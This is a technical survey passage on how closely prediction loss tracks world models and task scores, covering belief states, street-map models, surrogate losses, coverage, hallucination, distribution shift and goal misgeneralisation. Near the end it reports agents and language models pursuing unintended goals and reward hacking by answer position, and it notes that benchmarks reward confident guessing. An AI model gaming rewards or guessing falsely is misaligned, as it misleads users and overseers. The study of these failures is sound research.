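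A network can reach minimal loss without storing belief states in this linear form. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without it. Gradient descent tends to produce the linear pattern. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) that the internal steps also depart from the update formula above. In their small transformers, the attention layer, which combines information from earlier tokens, adds a separate correction for each of those tokens. This produces a different fractal, which the next layer turns into the belief-state pattern. According to *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025), recurrent networks also represent belief states linearly.

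In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built sources out of five simpler processes running in parallel. Tracking all five jointly takes 242 dimensions, while tracking them separately takes 10 in total. When the processes were independent, separate tracking was just as accurate, and the networks settled on about 10 dimensions. When they added dependencies that made separate tracking inaccurate, the networks still learned it first and used more dimensions only as training continued. A network whose loss is still somewhat above the minimum can thus have a systematically simplified model of its source.

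The pattern also appears in language models not trained on such sources. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models 20,000-token prompts generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The models' predictions were less impressive, with Qwen3.5-9B typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five tokens.

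Recovering a belief state from activations doesn't prove that training put it there. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers to within about 0.02 nats of the best possible loss and recovered their belief states with an R² of 0.78 to 0.93. The same method worked about as well on an untrained transformer, because even a random network's activations carry information about recent tokens. This seriously weakens any claim that rests on regression alone. It is less damaging to the 2024 experiments, where the fit improved during training, and to those of Balcells and colleagues, who also altered the activations and found that substituting an unrelated belief state made the models' predictions much worse.

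### Street maps and detours

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, each starting with an origin and a destination. The three data sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and random walks. After training, nearly 100% of each model's top predictions were legal turns.

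A predictor can have a high rate of legal predictions without containing any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a predictor that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 makes legal predictions in more than 99% of board positions, because columns are rarely full.

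Their own test takes two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination, and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. (*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) points out that grouping histories by their possible futures also underlies the belief-state work.) Out of a perfect score of 1, the random-walk model scored 0.50, the shortest-route model 0.10 and the altered-length model 0.05. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, they got streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, gave a much more accurate drawing.

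They also forced the models off course by replacing some of their turns with random legal ones. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Altered street lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

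The rows fail for different reasons. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the street network exactly if, after every legal route, it gives positive probability to all the legal turns and to no others. Minimal population loss on shortest routes doesn't meet this condition. In those data a legal turn off the shortest route has zero probability, and a route with a detour usually never occurs. A perfect predictor of shortest routes could therefore fail on detours, because its loss places no constraint on what it does there. (How networks behave when their inputs change is a separate subject.)

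Random walks can in principle take almost any legal route, so an exactly optimal predictor of them would handle detours. The random-walk model's failures must therefore come from its excess loss, and they fit the ε/p bound well. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside this model. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and for 89% of legal moves they could also read which intersection came next. The model used this information to choose turns. When they edited the activations to represent the taxi at another intersection, the model chose the correct turn for the new position in 93% of cases, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

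On their account, the model makes errors because it loses track of which intersection the taxi is at. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its activations, and when the signal for the current one weakens, the signal for another can dominate. The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the states in the test used to draw the map. If the model's excess loss were 0.01 nats per turn (a figure chosen for illustration), the bound would allow an excess of 10 nats per turn in those states.

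This reply only partly succeeds. When Beckmann and colleagues artificially strengthened the position signal, the score on the same-continuations test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1. The reply also fails for the models trained on shortest routes or altered street lengths, where the same reading method worked for only 13% and 17% of intersections. The original criticism still holds for those two models, but for the random-walk model it was a mistake to infer a bad map from bad routes.

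### Orbits without Newton

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a good predictor brings to a new task. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. When they trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, its predictions were poor. They searched for the formula that best described those predictions and found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

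The result is consistent with near-optimal prediction. The loss in the first stage of training doesn't include force, and one can predict an orbit without using force, as Kepler did from the geometry of ellipses. Even exactly minimizing population loss would not determine how the network extrapolates from a few examples of a new quantity. That depends on its inductive bias, which the experiment was designed to measure.

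The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the comparison model received the planets' masses directly and the transformer did not. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so its mass is hard to infer from its positions. The transformer's coordinates came in steps of about 0.014 astronomical units, and even Jupiter shifts the Sun by only about 0.005. The lack of masses doesn't easily explain the whole failure, though, because three of the five recovered laws don't depend on distance at all.

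Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. They trained networks on game records, then trained them further on small data sets that gave each board position an arbitrary label. A network that had learned to represent boards should give the same label to two records that lead to the same board. On a measure of this consistency where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.70, no better than one without the earlier training. A network trained to output the board itself often produced a wrong board with the same legal next moves as the right one. They concluded that the networks group positions by which moves are legal, which is what next-move prediction rewards most directly.

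Such grouping can coexist with a detailed model, however. In the taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar activations but remained individually distinguishable. The grouping also limited the damage when the model mistook one intersection for another, since a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the real one.

Changing the training objective can alter a model's internal map with little effect on its behaviour. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes also training transformers to predict their own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues compared two random-walk models of equal size, with and without this objective. They could read 95% of street connections from the activations with the objective, compared with 82% without it. The share of rides that stayed on real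 streets rose only from 96.7% to 97.3%.

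## Why a better predictor can do worse at a task

A lower population loss doesn't guarantee a higher score on a task, even if the task's inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. For example, suppose a coin lands H with probability 0.7, and an optional bet on H gains 1 or loses 3, so it is worth taking only if the probability of H is above 0.75. A forecast of 0.76 has an excess loss of 0.009 nats, compared with 0.082 nats for a forecast of 0.5. But someone who trusts the 0.76 forecast bets and loses 0.2 per round on average, while someone who trusts the 0.5 forecast abstains, which is optimal. The 0.76 forecast has the lower log loss because it is closer to 0.7, but the score depends only on which side of 0.75 a forecast falls.

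### Surrogate losses

Developers often can't train directly on the score they care about. A classifier's error rate, for example, changes only when an output crosses the boundary between two classes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Developers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss* that is easier to optimise.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this leads to the right decisions. In their setting each label y is +1 or −1, the classifier outputs a number f(x), and the sign of that number is the predicted class. The surrogate loss is φ(y·f(x)) for some function φ. If an input has label +1 with probability η, then an output of α has an expected loss of

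ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α).

A surrogate is *classification-calibrated* if, whenever η differs from 1/2, no output with the wrong sign minimises this expected loss. A classifier that exactly minimises a calibrated surrogate therefore predicts the more likely class on every input, if it can choose its output for each input separately.

Log loss is calibrated, as is any other convex φ with a well-defined, negative slope at zero. Bartlett and colleagues show why the slope must be well defined, using a function that equals e^(−2α) for α up to zero and e^(−α) above it. This function is convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero. For every η between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected loss is lowest at α = 0, so even a perfect minimiser gives the same output for an input that is positive 40% of the time and one that is positive 60% of the time.

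A surrogate can also be calibrated for one score and not for another, so *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) defines calibration relative to a loss matrix, which has one entry for each pair of prediction and true label. For example, the best output under the hinge loss, max(1 − α, 0), is +1 when η is above 1/2 and −1 when η is below it. This is enough to minimise the error rate, but it doesn't help with the bet on the coin, because the output is the same for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. Exactly minimising log loss gives η itself, from which one can calculate the best decision under any known loss matrix.

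In practice nobody minimises a surrogate exactly, as *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) points out. For near-minimisers, Bartlett and colleagues prove that

ψ(excess error rate) ≤ excess surrogate loss,

where the function ψ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, for its square ψ(θ) = θ², and for the exponential loss e^(−α) it is 1 − √(1 − θ²). An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 therefore allows an excess error rate of up to 1, 10 or 14 percentage points respectively. These are the best possible bounds without further assumptions, though tighter ones hold when few inputs have η close to 1/2. If some minimiser of the surrogate doesn't minimise the true error, no useful bound of this kind exists, according to *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016).

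### From excess log loss to regret

We can derive a similar bound for log loss and any task with rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose a system acts greedily, taking the action with the highest expected reward under the network's forecast q. The *total variation* distance TV between q and the true distribution p is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. Calculating an action's expected reward from q instead of p changes the result by at most TV.

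Let a be the best action under p, and let b be the action the system takes, which is the best under q. Then

reward of b under p ≥ reward of b under q − TV ≥ reward of a under q − TV ≥ reward of a under p − 2TV.

The regret is therefore at most 2TV. By Pinsker's inequality, an excess loss of ε nats means TV is at most √(ε/2), so the regret is at most √(2ε). Since the square root is concave, the same bound holds for averages over many contexts. With an average excess loss of 0.02 nats, the average TV is at most 0.1 and the average regret at most 0.2.

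This bound can't be improved much. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A is right with probability 0.6, but the network gives it a probability just under 0.5, so its excess loss is 0.0201 nats. The system then picks B, which is right with probability 0.4, so its regret is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Because of the square root, dividing the bound on regret by 10 requires dividing the excess loss by 100.

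Over a long answer, the excess losses of the individual tokens add up. At 0.01 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has an excess of 10 nats, and the bound on regret is √20, or about 4.5. Regret can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once the total excess reaches 0.5 nats, which takes only 50 tokens. To keep the bound at 0.2 for the whole 1,000-token answer, the excess would have to be 0.00002 nats per token.

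The model may still do well at the task. The 10 nats could come entirely from small errors in how often it prefers one synonym to another, which don't affect whether the answer is right. They could also come from a single decisive step in each proof, in which case the model would nearly always fail. The total excess loss is the same in both cases. (When a model generates text, its errors also change the later inputs, which the calculation ignores.)

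### Coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that stays informative for long answers. The paper studies *best-of-N* sampling, where a model generates N answers and a checker keeps the best one. If answers are either right or wrong, the success rate is called *pass@N*, the probability that at least one of the N answers is right. Best-of-N sampling is a realistic way to use a model when answers are easy to check, as with programs that come with tests. A right answer only has to be likely enough to turn up among the N attempts, even if it isn't the model's most likely answer.

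Let π be the source of the data, which gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and let π̂ be the model. The *coverage profile* is

Cov_N = the probability that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N, with y drawn from π.

It is the share of the source's responses that the model produces at most 1/N as often as the source does. A low value is good, despite the name.

Coverage and excess loss both summarize log[π(y|x)/π̂(y|x)]. Excess loss is its average, which is the KL divergence for the whole response, and Cov_N is the probability that it is at least log N. Two models can have the same average but very different tails. Suppose one model makes every response 2.7 times too rare because it puts the rest of its probability on responses that the source never gives. Another makes a tenth of the responses about 57,000 times too rare and the others slightly too common. Both have an excess loss of 1 nat.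 With N = 100, however, the first model has a Cov_N of 0, while the second has a Cov_N of 0.1 and will almost never produce the missing tenth.

Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage is enough for best-of-N sampling to succeed. If Cov_M is at most 1/2, then with N ≥ 2M·log(1/δ) attempts the model's expected reward is at most Cov_M + δ below the source's. The guarantee is useful only if the source itself gives good responses often enough.

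Good coverage is also necessary in the worst case. Suppose a task rewards only the responses that are at least 2N times less likely under the model than under the source. In N attempts, the model's chance of producing one is at most N × 1/(2N), or half, of the source's chance in one attempt, so the model falls short of the source by at least half of Cov_2N. This reward is chosen to target the model's weaknesses. On a particular task, a model with poor coverage can still do well, for example by reaching the right answers without ever using the source's wording.

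A low excess loss implies good coverage, because

Cov_N ≤ excess loss / (log N − 1), for N above e.

But for long responses this has the same weakness as the bound on regret. If the excess is 10 nats, guaranteeing a Cov_N of 0.1 takes N = e^101, or about 7 × 10^43 attempts.

### Why coverage can be good when the loss is high

One of Chen, Huang and colleagues' experiments shows how pessimistic that guarantee can be. They trained small transformers to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers, each containing four nodes. Some nodes are dead ends. The training data were a mixture of three kinds of graph:

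- 94% had a single valid path, which the networks learned quickly;
- 5% had two usable nodes in half of the layers, and the correct choice followed a rule too complicated to learn from the 512,000 training examples;
- 1% had 16 valid paths, from which the source chose at random.

By the end of training, the KL divergence from the source was proportional to the length of the path, but coverage did not depend on length. The graphs with the complicated rule explain most of this. If a network gives both options equal probability at every choice it can't work out, each of those choices adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence. A graph with 8 layers has four such choices, which add 2.8 nats, while one with 24 layers has twelve, which add 8.3 nats. But these graphs are only 5% of the data, so they can add at most 0.05 to Cov_N, however long the paths are.

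The same thing happens with a single rare symbol. Suppose a source emits 1 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, and a learner uses the frequency of 1s in a record of 1,000 symbols as its forecast probability of a 1. There is a 37% chance that the record contains no 1s, which makes the forecast zero. The population loss is then infinite, because the source can still emit a 1. But Cov_N is only 0.001, because the source gives the response the learner missed one time in a thousand.

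Chen, Huang and colleagues generalise this to a theorem about networks that minimise training log loss. Suppose that, for a fraction c of the source's responses, a candidate network's probability is at most 1/N of the true probability. In a large enough training set, roughly a fraction c of the examples will be such responses, and the candidate's loss on each will be at least log N higher than the true distribution's. The candidate can offset only a limited amount of this extra loss on the other examples. If c is large, its total training loss is therefore higher than the true distribution's, so it can't minimise training loss if the family of networks includes the true distribution.

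The argument requires only that the loss on badly covered examples is high, and how high doesn't matter. The bound on coverage therefore need not grow with response length or become infinite when a response is missing. Allowing more attempts, N, also helps, because part of the bound shrinks as 1/log N.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the training-loss optimum and that the model family can represent the source. Either assumption may fail in real training. As an example of the first failure, the paper proves that, for a simple family of sequence models, one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent can leave coverage that worsens with sequence length, and that rescaling the gradients fixes this. The next experiment shows what can happen when the network can't represent the source in practice.

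### Falling loss with falling scores

In another graph task, Chen, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on two classes of graph with opposite rules for choosing a path. One class made up 90% of the data and the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to identify the class, but doing so was too difficult for the network. During fine-tuning, its KL divergence fell steadily, while its coverage improved at first and then got worse. Every batch contained new examples, so overfitting can't explain why coverage got worse.

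A simplified calculation shows what went wrong. Suppose a network has learned both rules but can't determine which one applies, so it must split its probability between the two paths they give.

| Probability given to the common and the rare rule | Log loss per path | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% and 10% | 0.325 | 82% | 96.5% |

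The 90/10 split has the lowest log loss such a network can achieve. It is better for a single attempt but worse for ten, because ten attempts still miss the right path on about a third of the rare graphs. A network at the true population optimum would recognise the class and always succeed, so loss and score conflict only because this network falls short of that optimum.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Chen, Raventós and colleagues found a larger effect in a language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to answer 12,000 mathematics problems without written reasoning and tested it on 500 others.

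| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 epochs | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 epochs | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 epochs | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Training for four epochs works best when only one answer is taken per problem, but stopping after one epoch is best when thousands of answers can be checked. As training went on, the model became more confident in its preferred answers, but only a small portion of its highly confident answers were right. Extra attempts help little when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

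On a single problem, a model that gives the right answer with probability q has a pass@N of 1 − (1 − q)^N. This rises with q, so the model that does better with one attempt also does better with many. With two problems, the model that does better with one attempt can do worse with many. A model that always solves one problem and never solves the other scores 50% for every N. A model that gives each right answer a probability of 10% scores 10% with one attempt, overtakes the first model at seven attempts and reaches 99% at 44.

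The less confident model has the lower log loss in this example. Its loss is 2.3 nats per problem, whereas the confident model's loss is infinite on the problem it never solves. So the example doesn't show that population loss is a bad guide to pass@N. The table above compares training epochs, and after several passes over 12,000 problems the population loss may well have been rising while the training loss fell. The table is therefore clear evidence that training loss and task score can diverge, but weaker evidence about population loss than the graph experiment.

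As a remedy, Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained directly on the probability that at least one of N attempts is right. With N = 256, a model that gives the right answer 2% of the time already has a 99.4% chance of success, so it gains almost nothing by becoming more confident. Training this way limited the model's overconfidence and improved its pass@N scores.

Scores can also improve while validation loss gets worse. An early case was OpenAI's InstructGPT, released in 2022. Its developers first fine-tuned it on answers written by people, and validation loss began to rise after one epoch. They still trained it for 16 epochs because human raters preferred the later models and a network trained to predict human ratings scored them higher. Kopiczko and colleagues saw much the same pattern in their fine-tuned reasoning models.

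Choosing a model by the score developers care about does not always give the best result on that score. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 26 tabular data sets and a larger network on two collections of images. They compared validation losses with three measures of classification performance as ways to choose among the versions of a network saved during training. When training ran to the end first, choosing by the target measure often worked as well as choosing by a loss, or better. But when they also used the target measure to decide when to stop training, it could do worse than the losses. A plausible reason is that accuracy on a limited validation set can stay flat for several epochs while the network is still improving, so training stops too early. No criterion was best in every setting.

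### False statements from a good model of text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that even a well-trained model of error-free text will produce false statements. They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and compare the problem of generating valid statements with that of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging problem, half of the test statements come from the training distribution and half are chosen at random from E.

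Any language model can be used as such a judge. It accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates the statements that the judge accepts and how often they occur in the source.

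If the training data never mention a person, one date is valid as that person's birthday and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, which makes δ zero. The judge is wrong about every valid statement, so its error rate is 1/2. The theorem then gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which matches the 364/365 chance that a random date is wrong.

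A model at the exact population optimum would avoid these errors, but it would have to know every birthday, including those absent from the training data. Not knowing one adds log 365, or 5.9 nats, to the loss where the date appears. If one token in 100,000 is such a date, the average excess loss is only 0.00006 nats. A model with this excess loss would be extremely close to the population optimum and still wrong about nearly all of these birthdays.

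The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data indicates how many are missing from it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this idea, which comes from older statistical work on estimating unseen cases. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, then by this argument a base model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthday facts. The argument applies to models that remain well calibrated, and to facts like birthdays that a model can't infer from a pattern.

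A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be bad at predicting text in which people state birthdays. Pretraining therefore does little to encourage abstaining. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most benchmarks don't penalise wrong answers, so even a random guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues compare a model that correctly signals its uncertainty with an otherwise similar one that always guesses. The guessing model scores higher on most current benchmarks. Developers who select models by these scores will therefore favour guessing, even if users would prefer the other model. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

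### When loss does predict scores

Loss can still help predict performance. Chen, Huang and colleagues accept that more pretraining often leads to a stronger final model, and they cite several studies from 2024 that fit formulas for predicting benchmark scores from pretraining measures such as loss. They also cite four studies, three of them from 2025, in which loss was not enough to predict performance on later tasks, and lower loss sometimes went with worse performance. In their own graph experiment, KL divergence predicted success about as well as coverage did when N was small, and less well only when N was large.

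Part of this pattern follows from the mathematics. Suppose that each question has one acceptable answer and that the model samples a single response. Its expected score is then the average probability it gives to the right answers. Because the logarithm is concave,

expected score ≥ e^(−average loss per answer).

Loss on a task's own answers is a reliable guide to the score only when it is low. An average loss of 0.1 nats per answer guarantees a score of at least 90%, and 0.5 nats guarantees at least 61%. At 3 nats the guarantee is only 5%, but the actual score could be much higher. For example, a model that assigns probability 1 to the right answer on nine questions in ten, and has a loss of 30 nats on the tenth, also averages 3 nats but scores 90%.

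The mathematics problems were in the high-loss range, since a pass@1 of 7.4% implies an average loss of at least 2.6 nats per answer. On its own, a difference in loss between versions of that model is therefore weak evidence of a difference in their scores. Pretraining loss is an even less direct measure, because it averages over all kinds of text and the answers to any one benchmark are a tiny part of that average. It can predict the benchmark score if the models being compared improve on the benchmark's subject at about the same rate as on everything else. But two models with equal pretraining loss can score very differently on a mathematics test if one has seen more mathematics.

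## When the inputs change after training

Even a network at the population optimum has a guarantee only for inputs from P, the distribution that produced its training data. In use, it may receive other inputs because its surroundings change, for example when a hospital buys a new type of camera. The network's own outputs may also lead to such inputs, for example when a driving system drifts towards the kerb and has to steer from a position that no driver in its training data was ever in.

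### How much a change of inputs can cost

Let D be the deployment distribution, and let r(x) = D(x)/P(x), which is how many times as frequent situation x is in deployment as in training. Suppose that every situation in deployment also occurs in training, and that the correct output probabilities for each input stay the same. Then

L(f; D) = E[r(x)·ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

If no situation is more than C times as frequent in deployment as in training, and the loss is never negative, it follows that

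L(f; D) ≤ C·L(f; P).

This is the transfer inequality. It also holds for excess log loss, which can't be negative on any input. If the excess is 0.01 nats in training and C = 20, it is at most 0.2 nats in deployment. The earlier ε/p bound is the case where deployment contains only contexts from a set with total training probability p, so that C = 1/p. For the taxi model trained on random walks, C was at least 54 on the map test, because the states in which it tended to lose track of its position were 54 times as common there as in training.

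The equation also lets someone estimate the deployment loss from training data, by weighting each example's loss by an estimate of r. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that the resulting error is at most the largest possible loss times the average error in r.

Often a few inputs become vastly more frequent, so a C that covers every input is huge. Suppose instead that r exceeds a smaller C only on inputs that make up a fraction q of deployment, and that the excess loss on those inputs is at most G. The total excess in deployment is then at most Cε + qG, where ε is the excess in training. With C = 20, ε = 0.01, q = 1% and G = 5, the bound is 0.25 nats. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) similarly concludes that, in regression, whether a low training-domain error carries over depends on how often r is very large. If deployment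 includes situations that never occur in training, the total excess has no bound unless the loss in those situations is limited.

A change in the outputs is a different problem. It can make an optimal forecast suboptimal even when there is a limit on how much the loss can grow. Suppose the coin's probability of H moves from 0.7 to 0.9. H becomes 1.29 times as frequent and T becomes rarer, so the loss of any fixed forecast can rise by at most 29%. The loss of the 0.7 forecast falls from 0.611 to 0.441 nats, but its excess loss rises from zero to 0.116 because the best forecast is now 0.9.

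### Models that agree on held-out data and differ elsewhere

A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can return many predictors with about the same loss on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested for this by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet 50 times and fine-tuned BiT, a larger, extensively pretrained model, 30 times. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

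| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs was nearly the same in every run and poorly predicted which run would do well on the altered ones. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 25% of ordinary photographs from the object classes shared with ObjectNet, and to 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

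In the language experiment, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The judgements of all 100 models had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers then measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed.

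The population optimum can itself conflict with the task. In one case that D'Amour and colleagues cite, a skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carry real information about the label, so the population optimum uses them, and it will do badly on patients whom no surgeon has examined. More data from the same source won't help. Underspecification is a different problem, in which some of the near-optimal predictors would do well in deployment but held-out loss can't identify them.

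*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence per token between older language models that were trained only to predict text and differed only in their seed. The divergence fell sharply early in training, then rose, then slowly fell again, though the larger models reconverged faster and the smaller ones never did. Models at the exact population optimum would agree on every context that P produces, so the remaining divergence comes from excess loss. Agreement was worst on rare tokens and content words, which suggests that a deployment with many unusual words would expose differences that barely affect the average loss.

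### Goal misgeneralisation

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding its results instead of showing it correct outputs. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when such a policy remains competent in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations. It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level, but in a random place in the test levels. The agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

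"Get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward on every training level, so both policies have zero regret there, and further training on those levels could not separate them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity and proves that training in such an environment may lead to goal misgeneralisation. The goal the policy appears to pursue then depends on inductive bias, which can be hard to guess. When Langosco and colleagues let agents pass through the end wall, the agents kept going right all 114 times they reached it, so "run to the wall" was also a wrong description of their behaviour. Agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

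Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. The transfer inequality helps to explain why so few levels can matter. C is infinite without these levels, so even a perfect training score guarantees nothing about the test. Adding them makes every test level occur in training at least a fiftieth as often as in the test, which lowers C to 50. An agent whose average training score is within 0.2% of the best possible can then fall short by at most 10% in the test.

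A policy can still succeed without a guarantee. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the agents learned to find coins anywhere, although most of the test positions never occurred in training.

If few levels distinguish the two goals, a policy with the wrong goal has low average regret but high worst-case regret. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore studies training that minimises the worst-case regret over levels. It also gives evidence that the failing policies were pursuing the wrong goal rather than simply being incompetent. The policies did well on levels where the two goals coincide, and where the goals conflict, they scored high on the wrong goal when they scored low on the true one.

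More recent experiments extend these results. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether an agent's training pipeline predicts its behaviour, using agents from more than 100 pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) adapts CoinRun to language models by training them on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always option A. The models learned to choose by position, and their behaviour also shifted on data they were not trained on. Because the bias is artificial and extreme, the experiment shows that language models can fail this way, but not how often they do after ordinary training.

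### Errors that change the next input

In *behaviour cloning*, a learner trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's next action, then acts on its predictions. If its action differs from the expert's in a fraction m of the situations the expert encounters, it will make Tm mistakes on average over T steps in those situations. But one mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encounters, where it has had no training and may make another.

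Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if the task loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total task loss exceeds the expert's by at most T²m. With m = 0.01 and T = 100, this bound is 100, whereas it would be 1 if errors did not compound.

A bound of 100 rules nothing out here, because 100 is also the highest possible cost over 100 steps. The learner would reach it only by making all its mistakes at the first step and never recovering. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a less contrived example, a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner is wrong 1% of the time when its input is the correct previous output. When it has to use its own previous output instead, the paper's formula still gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

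Errors compound less if they are easy to repair. Suppose that after any wrong action the expert could take over and keep the extra cost to at most u. If the learner makes mistakes at rate m in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTm. With u = 1, this gives the earlier figure of 1 again. Ordinary behaviour cloning doesn't control that mistake rate, because all its data come from situations the expert reached. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, repeatedly lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in each situation the learner reached. After each round, it adds the answers to the training data and retrains the learner. They used it to train programs to play a racing game and Super Mario Bros.

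Language models can also do worse after their own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total over a long series of easy steps. Their accuracy per step fell as the series went on, and they made more errors when their earlier errors were in the context. Asking them to check their work did not fully fix this. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only on tasks that don't depend on anything older. According to the summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), increasing model size from 4 to 32 billion parameters didn't remove the effect, but letting the model reason in writing before each answer did. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that routinely reason in this way.

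### Counting episodes instead of steps

The quadratic bound takes the mistake rate per step as given. But longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from, so a learner trained on the same number of recordings may have a lower mistake rate per step. We can account for this by counting whole episodes.

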